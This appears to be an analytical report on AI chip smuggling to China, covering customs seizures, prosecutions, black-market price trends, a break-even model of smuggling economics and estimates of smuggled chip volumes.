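When Lui was allegedly using this route, Malaysian officers had little reason to stop a server just because it contained an American chip. On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit for high-performance AI chips of American origin. The rule covers exports and goods that only pass through the country, so a shipper who transfers chips between planes there can break Malaysian as well as American law.

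On 5 June 2026, customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport. The servers were worth RM52.9 million, or about US$13 million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, whose headline gives the value in Singapore dollars. The shipment's papers described them as "computer components". They had arrived by air and were due to leave for another Asian country, which the airport's customs director would not name.

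A free trade zone lets companies land goods and send them on without formally importing them. This suits smugglers because customs officers have no import tax to collect on goods in transit, so they have less reason to open a crate. The customs director said the shippers had listed Malaysia as a transit stop to get around restrictions at the destination. That plan depended on Malaysia not requiring its own permit.

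On 15 October officers at the same airport found another 30 servers in the free trade zone. These were also in transit between two Asian countries and were listed as electronic components in their papers. The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that customs valued them at RM49.5 million, about $12 million.

The October load was worth nearly as much as the June one, although it held fewer than half as many servers. Each server was worth about RM735,000 in June and RM1.65 million in October, which suggests that the later ones held newer chips. Customs did not identify the models in either case.

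Officials suspect one syndicate of both attempts and link it to at least five cases, with seizures worth more than RM100 million in total. The June and October shipments alone were worth RM102.4 million, so the other cases were probably much smaller, unless the total was well above RM100 million. For each of these two shipments, officers called in a Malaysian company that had handled it, but they announced no charges.

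The Malaysian officers stopped the goods in the transit country before the last flight, which nobody had done with Lui's servers. They have not explained why they chose those shipments, so they may have acted on a tip.

### How investigators found the cargo

Border or cargo officers stopped at least three loads, one in Atlanta and two in Kuala Lumpur, worth about $31 million together. Agents using information from a source found about the same amount in the New Jersey warehouse. The hardware that prosecutors say got through in the Hao Global, Super Micro and Lui cases was worth roughly $860 million. These figures cover only known cases and don't give a seizure rate, but the largest alleged shipments among them passed every border on their route.

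The public evidence is different in most of the American cases. Prosecutors cite bank records and emails against Lui, messages against Zheng, and a recording in the Super Micro case. The ALX Solutions case involves an alleged trade from the Los Angeles area worth tens of millions of dollars. Agents searched the company's office and seized its owners' phones. The Justice Department says the agents found messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade the controls.

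Such evidence does not necessarily show how a case began, because prosecutors write charging papers to set out their proof and often leave out what first made them suspicious. The New Jersey operation is the only one here where the public record clearly shows a tip, an undercover agent and a cooperating employee. The record does not show how many of the others started with an informant or a bank's report of a strange payment.

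Investigators who work from records can reach organisers who never touch the cargo, but they usually do so late. Agents arrested Lui almost two years after the period of his alleged sales ended. Prosecutors charged the Super Micro defendants ten months after the sales worth $510 million, when the chips were already in China. Records can also fail in court. EconoTimes reviewed five American prosecutions and found that a ruling had excluded key evidence in one of them.

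Punishment has been rare so far. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The defendant was probably one of the two people charged in the ALX case.

The table is current as of early December 2026. "Not public" in the air column means that all or part of the route has been made public, but not whether the goods flew.

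| Case | Goods | Air leg | Check that failed | How it came to light | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 7,032 H100s and H200s ordered for $160.8 million; about $50 million worth reached China | New York to Singapore to Hong Kong; later an air-freight site near Toronto | Supplier's check on its customer; export declarations | Cargo stop in Atlanta; then a tip, an undercover agent and a cooperating employee | Hsu pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty, trial postponed in June |
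| Florida | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s reportedly stopped | Not public; through Malaysia and Thailand | Supplier's check on a sham property company | First lead not public; wire transfers are evidence | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 |
| Zheng and Kelly | AI chips | Not public | Not public | First lead not public; messages are evidence | Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 |
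| ALX Solutions | AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Not public; through Malaysia and Singapore | Control of onward shipment | First lead not public; phones held messages | One sentence of a year and a day, probably in this case |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers sold; over $510 million worth allegedly diverted | Not public; through Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Inspections after delivery | First lead not public; a recording is evidence | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is a fugitive |
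| Greg Lui | Over $300 million of servers | Not public; Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur for one order | Control of onward shipment | First lead not public; bank records and emails are evidence | Awaiting trial |
| Taiwan | 130 B300 servers ordered; 74 allegedly reached China | Not public; reportedly through Japan and Indonesia | Site inspection before the sale | Not public | Prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 |
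| Kuala Lumpur, June | 72 servers | Into Kuala Lumpur from an unnamed origin | None in Malaysia; false cargo description at origin | Customs inspection | Investigation open; no charges announced |
| Kuala Lumpur, October | 30 servers | Through Kuala Lumpur between two unnamed Asian countries | None in Malaysia; false cargo description at origin | Customs inspection | Investigation open; no charges announced |

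## How the price gap widened in 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025, when servers worth $510 million allegedly went from Super Micro to China, a smuggler could sell an eight-GPU Blackwell system there for about 50% more than its US price. By November 2026, traders in Shenzhen were asking five or six times the US price for the system's successor. Most known prices from this period are asking prices, so buyers may have paid less.

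### From under $500,000 to more than $3 million

The figures for summer 2025 are the best supported, because the Financial Times reviewed sales contracts and company filings and interviewed people involved in the deals. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* reports that a system with eight B200s sold for 3 to 3.5 million yuan, about 50% above the US price. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* reports that one company in Anhui province and its affiliates had sold nearly $400 million worth of these systems since mid-May, at $489,000 each. That comes to about 800 systems. The price had fallen since the start of the year, when Blackwell was new and distributors were asking more than $600,000 for an eight-chip server, according to Arpu's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips*.

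Nvidia and its partners began shipping the B300 in September 2025. Industry sources told Reuters that a server with eight of them cost about 4 million yuan in China late that year and 7 million by the end of April 2026, while the US price rose from about $500,000 to $550,000, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. At the exchange rate of late 2025, 4 million yuan was about $560,000, or 12% more than the US price.

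By June the price had passed 8 million yuan, and prices for older and smaller products had also risen. Servers built on Nvidia's 2020 A100 went from 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000, and the RTX 6000 Pro workstation card went from 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, from Tom's Hardware, reports these Financial Times figures but converts 600,000 yuan to both $82,000 and $67,000. The correct figure is $88,000, at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The $67,000 figure looks like a conversion into pounds. In *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, Thubron converts the late 2025 price of 4 million yuan to $589,000 using the mid-2026 exchange rate, which overstates the earlier dollar price because the yuan had since strengthened.

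The black-market price of the H200, a cheaper chip than the B300, also rose. In January 2026, a black-market server with eight H200s cost about $330,000, 50% above Nvidia's official price for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. By the end of October, a seller was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), according to a Reuters source cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

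The steepest rise came in the autumn. Washington Post reporters visited Huaqiangbei, the Shenzhen electronics district, in November. A trader named Wu phoned his suppliers and quoted 20 million yuan for a B300 server, and other stalls asked $3 million to $3.4 million, according to The Insider, a Russian-language news site. Wu said the price had been $2 million two months earlier. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the price at $2.8 million on 9 November. In early December, three resellers told the South China Morning Post that the price was about 22 million yuan, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026).

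The table converts yuan prices to dollars at the approximate exchange rate of the day, which fell from 7.2 yuan to the dollar in July 2025 to 6.7 in autumn 2026. All the Chinese prices are asking prices or traders' estimates, except those for the B200, which are based partly on contracts.

| When | Product | Price in China | US price | Markup | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Eight-GPU Blackwell server | Over $600,000 | Not known | Not known | Arpu |
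| July 2025 | B200 system | 3m to 3.5m yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) | $280,000 to $326,000 | 50% | Tom's Hardware |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | 4m yuan ($560,000) | $500,000 | 12% | The Standard |
| Late 2025 | A100 server | 200,000 yuan ($28,000) | Not known | Not known | Tom's Hardware |
| January 2026 | H200 server | $330,000 | $220,000 (official price for China) | 50% | Tom's Hardware |
| January 2026 | RTX 6000 Pro | 50,000 yuan ($7,100) | $8,500 | None; 16% cheaper | Tom's Hardware |
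| April 2026 | B300 server | 7m yuan ($1.03m) | $550,000 | 87% | The Standard |
| June 2026 | B300 server | Over 8m yuan ($1.18m) | $400,000 to $550,000 | 115% to 195% | Tom's Hardware |
| June 2026 | A100 server | Up to 600,000 yuan ($88,000) | Not known | Not known | Tom's Hardware |
| June 2026 | RTX 6000 Pro | Up to 130,000 yuan ($19,100) | $8,500 | 125% | Tom's Hardware |
| September 2026 | B300 server | $2m | $500,000 to $600,000 | 230% to 300% | The Insider |
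| End of October 2026 | H200 server | Over 6m yuan ($900,000) | About $300,000 | 200% | CNA |
| November 2026 | B300 server | $3m to $3.4m | $500,000 to $600,000 | 400% to 580% | The Insider |
| Early December 2026 | B300 server | 22m yuan ($3.3m) | $770,000 to $1.2m | 170% to 330% | Freedom Bunker |

The October row uses the usual price of an H100 server as the H200's US price, so the true markup was probably a little lower. January's price of $330,000 was only about 10% above that same US price. The 50% figure compares it with the lower price Nvidia had set for China.

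The US price of a B300 server matters more, and estimates of it differ by a factor of three. The Financial Times put it at nearly $400,000. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, estimated $500,000 to $600,000. In December, the South China Morning Post consulted third-party listings that ranged from $770,000 to $1.2 million, depending on the manufacturer. Nvidia doesn't publish a price. A smuggler turned away by authorised sellers may well have to pay those listed prices, which would make the markup nearer 200% than 500%.

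### Evidence that buyers pay such prices

Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай* reports that the Post's reporters saw RTX 5090 and RTX 6000 Pro cards but could not confirm that the B300 servers were in stock. Traders keep their goods in warehouses in Shenzhen and Hong Kong and show them only to buyers who have paid in advance. One Shenzhen reseller said that B300 servers had long been out of stock and that buyers had to settle for an H200, an H100 or even an A100, according to 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*. If sellers cannot deliver B300 servers, their quotes are weak evidence of what the servers sell for.

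EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an named a supplier for two H200 plug-in cards at 437,350 yuan each, about $65,000. Eight cards at that price would cost about 3.5 million yuan, compared with the 6 million that a seller wanted for a whole H200 server that month. The rest of the server and the faster links between its chips account for some of the difference, but buyers may also be paying less than sellers ask. The procurement notice did not confirm that the cards had arrived or where they came from.

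A bank loan, however, suggests a large price gap. In late November Bloomberg used a public warranty database to trace a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, to a data centre in Shanghai. According to Freedom Bunker, the owner had pledged the rack as collateral for a $14 million loan, or about $194,000 per chip. A rack of the slightly older GB200 type costs around $3 million in the United States. The bank may also have relied on the borrower's income, but lenders seldom advance more than they think the collateral is worth, so this one apparently valued the rack at several times its American price.

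### Why prices rose

Enforcement reduced the supply first. The B300's price had been climbing since the start of 2026, and The Standard's sources said it rose sharply after American prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, Super Micro's co-founder, in March. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations, which closed routes that traders had used to re-export servers. In July Nvidia cut its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips by more than half, according to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026). Each of these measures reduced the number of people who could place the convincing orders that smugglers need.

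China was also restricting imports of Nvidia chips at the time. In autumn 2025 customs teams began inspecting data-centre hardware at major ports. They looked first for the H20 and the RTX 6000D, which Nvidia designed to comply with American rules, and later for all advanced semiconductors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report*. In January 2026, weeks after President Trump approved H200 sales, Chinese customs began holding H200s at the border. Beijing wants its companies to rely on Huawei and other domestic suppliers. In May it banned imports of several more Nvidia models, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which summarises a New York Post article.

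The policy has since softened a little. Several large Chinese internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s, and intermediaries have moved smaller quantities by indirect routes. But two people told Reuters that in November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. That is enough for 75,000 eight-GPU servers. The estimate is close to the roughly 580,000 chips that the US Commerce Department had approved for sale to Chinese companies early in the year, but it is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 a chip, the stock would be worth $12 billion, five times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of these chips as sold, or the estimate is too high.

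American enforcement does not explain a large part of the H200's markup, because Washington had licensed sales of the H200s stocked in Hong Kong, a short drive from Shenzhen. If Beijing let those chips in, the black-market price of an H200 would probably fall quickly. The price of a B300 might fall too, since some buyers would choose an H200 instead.

Demand grew throughout this period. According to Morgan Stanley, three Chinese developers, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen team, reported that use of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads or writes, rose as much as six- or sevenfold between December 2025 and the following February and March. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a slower product that Nvidia is allowed to sell in China, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. A growing worldwide shortage of memory raised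 the price of every kind of AI hardware.

Most of the rise to $3 million came before the American rule of November 2026, although press reports often connect the two. The rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent from data centres abroad. CNA's source put Blackwell servers above 20 million yuan by the end of October, more than two weeks before the Commerce Department announced the rule on 16 November. The December price of 22 million yuan is at most 10% higher. Buyers may have expected the rule, and Nvidia had already begun to restrict how much its partners abroad could rent to Chinese customers, as Downing reported a week before the announcement.

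The rule may not yet have had its main effect on demand. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented computing abroad made up about 24% of China's total, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, according to Kasanmascheff's *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers*, so some customers will not lose access until mid-February 2027.

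Outside China the rule has had the opposite effect on prices. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers have offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. The hourly rent for one B300 in the United States fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November, while B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10%. GZERO Media reported that in 2024 A100s were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. By mid-2026 a Financial Times survey found that Chinese rents matched or exceeded American ones.

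### How many shipments a smuggler can afford to lose

A smuggler buys a server for B, spends c on moving it and sells it for S. With probability p, officers seize it on the way. The smuggler then receives nothing and pays a penalty worth F as well. The expected profit, meaning the average over many attempts, is

(1 − p)S − B − c − pF.

The purchase and the transport cost money whether or not the server arrives, so B and c appear in full. The sale brings in money only when the server gets through, and the penalty applies only when it does not. Setting the expression to zero and solving for p gives the break-even seizure rate, the share of shipments that officers would have to catch before smuggling stopped paying:

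p = (S − B − c) / (S + F).

If transport and penalties cost nothing, the seizure rate at which smugglers break even is (S − B)/S, where S is the sale price and B is the purchase price. This is the same as the gross margin. In July 2025, a B200 system cost about $326,000 and sold for $489,000, so the smuggler kept $163,000 from each sale, or 33% of the sale price. Officers would have had to seize one shipment in three to remove the profit.

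| Product and date | Purchase cost (B) | Sale price (S) | Break-even seizure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 system, July 2025 | $326,000 | $489,000 | 33% |
| B300 server, late 2025 | $500,000 | $560,000 | 11% |
| B300 server, April 2026 | $550,000 | $1.03m | 47% |
| B300 server, June 2026 | $550,000 | $1.18m | 53% |
| B300 server, November 2026 | $550,000 | $3m | 82% |
| B300 server, December 2026, bought at the highest US listing | $1.2m | $3.3m | 64% |

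In late 2025 a smuggler who lost one in nine B300 servers would only have broken even, but a year later a smuggler could lose four in five and still make a small profit. At November's prices, smuggling would be profitable even if each load had to cross three borders and officers at each one stopped 40% of the loads that reached them, a far higher share than any customs service has stopped with these goods. Only 22% of loads would get through (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

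Spending $10,000 on freight lowers the rate for a server only slightly, from 81.7% to 81.3%. Bribes, front companies and middlemen can cost much more, and if they cost $500,000 per server, the rate would drop to 65%.

Thieves have even less to lose, because they pay nothing for the goods. With B at zero, their break-even rate before transport and penalties is 100%. The value of stolen cargo in California rose 29% in 2026, from $277 million to $356 million, and the New York Post attributed the increase mainly to Nvidia's AI hardware. Keith Lewis of Verisk CargoNet, which tracks cargo theft, described thieves who pose as truck drivers to collect servers from warehouses and then sell them abroad. The newspaper considers China the most likely destination but has not traced the servers there.

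### One workstation card in a suitcase

A traveller can carry an RTX 6000 Pro, but taking one from the United States to China in January 2026 would have been unprofitable. The card cost $8,500 in the United States and about $7,100 in China, so the courier would have lost about $1,400 before paying for a ticket.

By June the Chinese price had reached as much as $19,100. A courier who buys a $1,000 return ticket just for the delivery gains $9,600, so the break-even rate is 9,600/19,100, or 50%. The rate is 55% for someone who was flying home anyway, since there is no extra fare. If the courier carries four cards on the same $1,000 ticket, the fare falls to $250 a card and the rate is 54%.

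These figures are upper limits. The $19,100 is the top of the range that traders gave, and it is the price a user would pay. A courier would normally sell to a dealer, who also needs to make a profit. If the dealer keeps 20%, a courier who bought a ticket gains about $5,800 and the break-even rate falls to 38%. The American price may also have risen since the card's launch.

An H200 plug-in card is worth more for its weight than an RTX 6000 Pro. If the card costs about $30,000 abroad and sells at the price in the Xi'an university's order, a courier who carries one on a $1,000 ticket would gain about $34,000. Couriers could lose about half the cards and still break even. The gain is about 3.5 times that on an RTX 6000 Pro, but only 1.4% of the $2.45 million price difference on a B300 server in November 2026. At those prices, an organiser with access to freight has little reason to send cards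 in suitcases.

### What a prison risk does to the sum

Besides the 20-year maximum sentence, breaking American export rules can bring fines of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Kathimerini's *Η Κίνα απέκτησε πρόσβαση σε προηγμένα τσιπ της Nvidia*. To include prison in the formula, a smuggler has to decide how much money would make up for it. People will disagree about that, so the table uses several values of F. For the card, it uses the June price and a $1,000 ticket, and for the server, November's price and no transport cost.

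| Penalty when caught (F) | Break-even rate, one RTX 6000 Pro | Break-even rate, one B300 server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 82% |
| $10,000 | 33% | 81% |
| $100,000 | 8% | 79% |
| $1 million | 0.9% | 61% |
| $10 million | 0.1% | 19% |

Even if officers caught only one smuggler in ten, a penalty as bad as losing $100,000 would deter a courier carrying one card, but it would make almost no difference to someone moving a $3 million server.

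But F is the average penalty for everyone who gets caught, and most of them may never be prosecuted. No airline passenger is publicly known to have faced an export-control charge over AI chips. Suppose a courier counts a year in prison as a $200,000 loss. If every seizure led to a year in prison, the break-even rate for the card would be about 4%. If only one seizure in a hundred did, F would be $2,000 and the break-even rate would be 45%, barely below the rate with no penalty. The chance of prosecution therefore matters much more to a courier than the 20-year maximum sentence.

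The formula also omits the risk of later prosecution, because it counts punishment only when cargo is seized. In the largest American cases, prosecutors charged organisers long after the servers had allegedly arrived. A fuller version would subtract qG, where q is the chance of a later prosecution and G is the smuggler's resulting loss in dollars, including any profits a court takes away. Smugglers would then face some deterrent even if no cargo were seized. If a smuggler who handled a single B300 server counted a conviction as a $10 million loss, a 25% chance of one would cancel the $2.45 million difference. Someone who sold a hundred servers would make $245 million before costs, so the same conviction would deter them far less unless the court also took the proceeds.

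The person who faces prison often does not keep the profits. One student, for example, was paid $600 to carry six chips from Singapore.

### Why stricter enforcement also raises the reward

When officers catch more shipments, each smuggler's costs go up and some stop trading. The remaining ones have fewer competitors, buyers bid against each other for what is left, and the price rises. If competition between smugglers were strong enough to remove all profit, the price would settle at

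S = (B + c + pF) / (1 − p).

If a server costs $550,000 and smugglers have no other costs, they break even at a price of $611,000 when 10% of servers are seized, and at $1.1 million when 50% are seized. The higher price covers the lost servers, so smugglers are no better off on average. A rising price can therefore be a sign that enforcement is working, because buyers in China are getting less for their money.

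But seizures alone could explain a price of $3 million only if officers seized 82% of all shipments, and no public evidence suggests that they seize nearly that many. Much of the gap must have another cause, most likely that few people can still obtain B300 servers now that Nvidia and its partners vet their Asian customers more strictly. With so few competitors, those who can get the servers can charge far more than their costs. Tighter controls have increased their profit on each sale, which also gives newcomers a reason to try to enter the trade.

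Wu told the Post that the price rises when the American authorities or Nvidia restrict supply, but that beyond a certain point demand becomes very low, which is bad for business. When a server sold for $2 million in China, the difference between the Chinese and American prices was about $1.45 million. At $3 million, the difference is about $2.45 million, so six sales now bring in as much as ten did before. If the higher price drives away more than about 40% of buyers, traders as a group earn less.

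Buyers might give up because high server prices take too long to recover through rent. In April 2026 a B300 server in China rented for as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. At that rent, a company that bought one at that month's price of 7 million yuan would recover its money in about three years, before paying for electricity. At 20 million yuan it would take almost nine years, longer than the chips are likely to remain useful, unless rents had also risen sharply. Smuggled servers also come without Nvidia's support or repairs. Some Chinese companies have responded by renting instead. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese suppliers, 方 reports.

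### Gross margin and profit

A server bought for $550,000 and sold for $3 million has a gross margin of 82%. Reports that describe the $2.45 million difference as the smuggler's profit leave out nearly all the costs between the purchase and the sale.

If the seller pays Chinese value-added tax and the $3 million price includes it, about $345,000 goes to the state. If officers also seize one shipment in five, the average return falls to roughly $1.6 million for each server bought. Several people share that. Wu had no server himself and had to phone his suppliers. He told the Post that he gets his hardware from Hong Kong and doesn't know where it was before that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. Somebody must have bought the server from an authorised seller under a false name or purpose, and somebody else probably handled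 the freight. Each adds a markup, and the trader at the market stall may keep only a small part of the total.

Money is also tied up during delivery, which two of the resellers who spoke to the South China Morning Post said takes several weeks or longer. Traders in Huaqiangbei take payment in advance, which passes some of the risk to the buyer, who may lose the money if the server never arrives.

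One trader in China told the New York Post that acquaintances in the business had been earning about 100 million yuan ($15 million) a month. The claim is not absurd, since that equals the price gap on six B300 servers at November's prices, before expenses. The trader didn't say whether the figure was revenue or profit.

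## How many chips were smuggled, and how few can have gone in luggage

Nobody has counted the AI chips that smugglers have brought into China. Researchers have estimated the number from court cases, interviews with traders and trade records, and their central estimates have grown from hundreds of chips in 2023 to hundreds of thousands in 2025. Almost none of the chips in the known cases were carried in luggage, although this kind of smuggling also leaves the fewest records.

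### From hundreds of chips to 140,000 a year

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), put the number of restricted chips reaching China that year in the hundreds, or plausibly the low thousands. This was a guess based on little more than press reports from Shenzhen and a social media video of someone who seemed to have four H100s.

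In the same research, Grunewald and Fist forecast that 12,500 chips would be smuggled into China in 2024 if Chinese buyers made a concerted effort, with a 50% chance that the number would be higher. They worked out how smugglers could buy chips in third countries and move them to China, then simulated how many would get through. Depending on the assumptions, the results ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. They had almost no data on real smuggling and offered the forecast mainly as a sign that it could happen on a large scale.

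By June 2025 Grunewald and Fist had concluded that the concerted effort was under way. They estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000, which was 11 times the earlier forecast. Their model had two routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, front companies pose as cloud providers, order in bulk from server makers and send some of the hardware on to China. For each route they multiplied the number of sellers or fronts by the number of chips each might handle. They ran this calculation many times in a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values at random from ranges that fitted press reports.

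They also checked the result against online listings. Server sellers who gave a stock figure reported about 1,200 GPUs each on average, and sellers of single cards reported about 400. Those averages imply a total stock of nearly 100,000 GPUs across the 57 server listings and 75 card listings they found. This is weak support, because only some sellers on one of the three sites gave a figure, and traders who buy from one another may advertise the same goods twice. However, the largest deals probably never appear in a public listing.

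### Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the most detailed estimate so far and covers smuggling through the end of 2025. Its total is in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power. A chip's value in this unit is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). Epoch AI counts an A100 as about 0.3 H100-equivalents and a B200 as about 2.5.

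The group made two estimates of how many chips were smuggled, one based on chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain and the other on chips resold in China. The two numbers should roughly match, because a smuggled chip has to leave the supply chain and then reach a buyer.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI listed 12 cases from indictments and investigative journalism, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

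| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | 39% |
| Ten other cases | about 29,000 | about 28,000 | 10% |
| Of which the student from Singapore | 6 | 1.9 | 0.0007% |

Two uncertain cases therefore account for nine-tenths of the total. The Super Micro row counts all $2.5 billion of servers in the scheme as diverted. Prosecutors allege that most of them went to China, but have put a value on that diversion for only $510 million of servers. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the table includes the remaining 50,000, though nobody has shown that they are in China. A strict count would exclude the Megaspeed chips and include only the $510 million of Super Micro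 servers, for a total of about 60,000 H100-equivalents.

To allow for these doubts, Epoch AI's model counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips, then subtracts roughly another 20% for inaccurate reporting. With middle values throughout, the estimate is about 150,000 H100-equivalents.

The model then adds undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that public cases reveal about a quarter of the total, which raises the estimate from 150,000 H100-equivalents to 600,000. The full simulation, which varies every input at once, has a median of about 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI varies from 10% to 80% (a footnote puts the upper end at 60%). The total would be about 190,000 if journalists and investigators have found 80% of the trade, and 1.5 million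 if they have found 10%. No one has measured the detection rate for chips, and the group based its figure partly on a comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). For 2025, it uses a wider range for the number of sellers and allows for larger sales from April to July, when the US government was blocking the H20. It also adds about a fifth for chips that never pass through a broker. The median is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

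Blending the two gives the published result of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The blended range is narrower than either original range, which would be reasonable if the two estimates were independent, but they share some evidence. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and much of the resale model comes from Grunewald and Fist. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 also starts from their 2024 figure, so the similar totals in the table below are weaker confirmation than they appear. The ranges come from Epoch AI's comparison.

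| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
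| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. By its median estimate, smuggled hardware would account for roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, it would account for most of China's.

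A more recent allegation could raise the total. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, The Information reported that a network of companies in China and Singapore helped move around 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to China, and linked Megaspeed to the network. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed is still open. These chips are H100s, H200s and some A100s, while those missing from Megaspeed's inventory seem to be mostly Blackwells, so the two figures may largely count different chips.

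### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs records

Trade statistics offer a check that does not depend on informants or prosecutors. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

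Smuggling would produce such a gap if shippers lied about the goods when they left Malaysia but declared them truthfully in China. That makes sense, because for most of the period Chinese customs had no reason to stop a server whose importer declared it and paid the tax.

But the two countries' figures would differ even if everyone were honest. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually don't, though this adds only a few per cent. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Rerouting matters more. A server that goes from Malaysia to Shenzhen through Hong Kong may appear in Malaysian records as an export to Hong Kong and in Chinese records as an import from Malaysia. Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may be missing from export totals, and two customs services can put the same machine under different codes. The server figures also include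 ordinary machines that need no American licence. Together these causes could account for a good part of the $3.2 billion, so the comparison is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

Malaysia had hardware that could be diverted. Taiwan's exports of computer systems there reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The increase also has innocent explanations, since Malaysia was building its own data centres and buyers were hurrying to order before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect.

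If the whole gap were H100 servers at $300,000 each, it would be about 85,000 chips, or 13% of the 660,000. If it were B200 systems at the $489,000 they sold for in China in 2025, it would be about 52,000 chips, equivalent to 130,000 H100s, or 20% of the 660,000. Either share is believable for one route. The comparison can't count chips carried in luggage, because a card that a traveller doesn't declare appears in neither country's records.

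### Chips named in contracts and shipping data

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, searched for individual transactions. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of much larger contracts with small suppliers. The group had previously found $6.48 million of such purchases in government records from several earlier years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

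C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, in trade data for 2023 to 2025. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Tom's Hardware reports that one Hong Kong company handled $8.7 million of this trade on a single day in March 2025. Some records had no weight or freight cost, and some had suspiciously round values.

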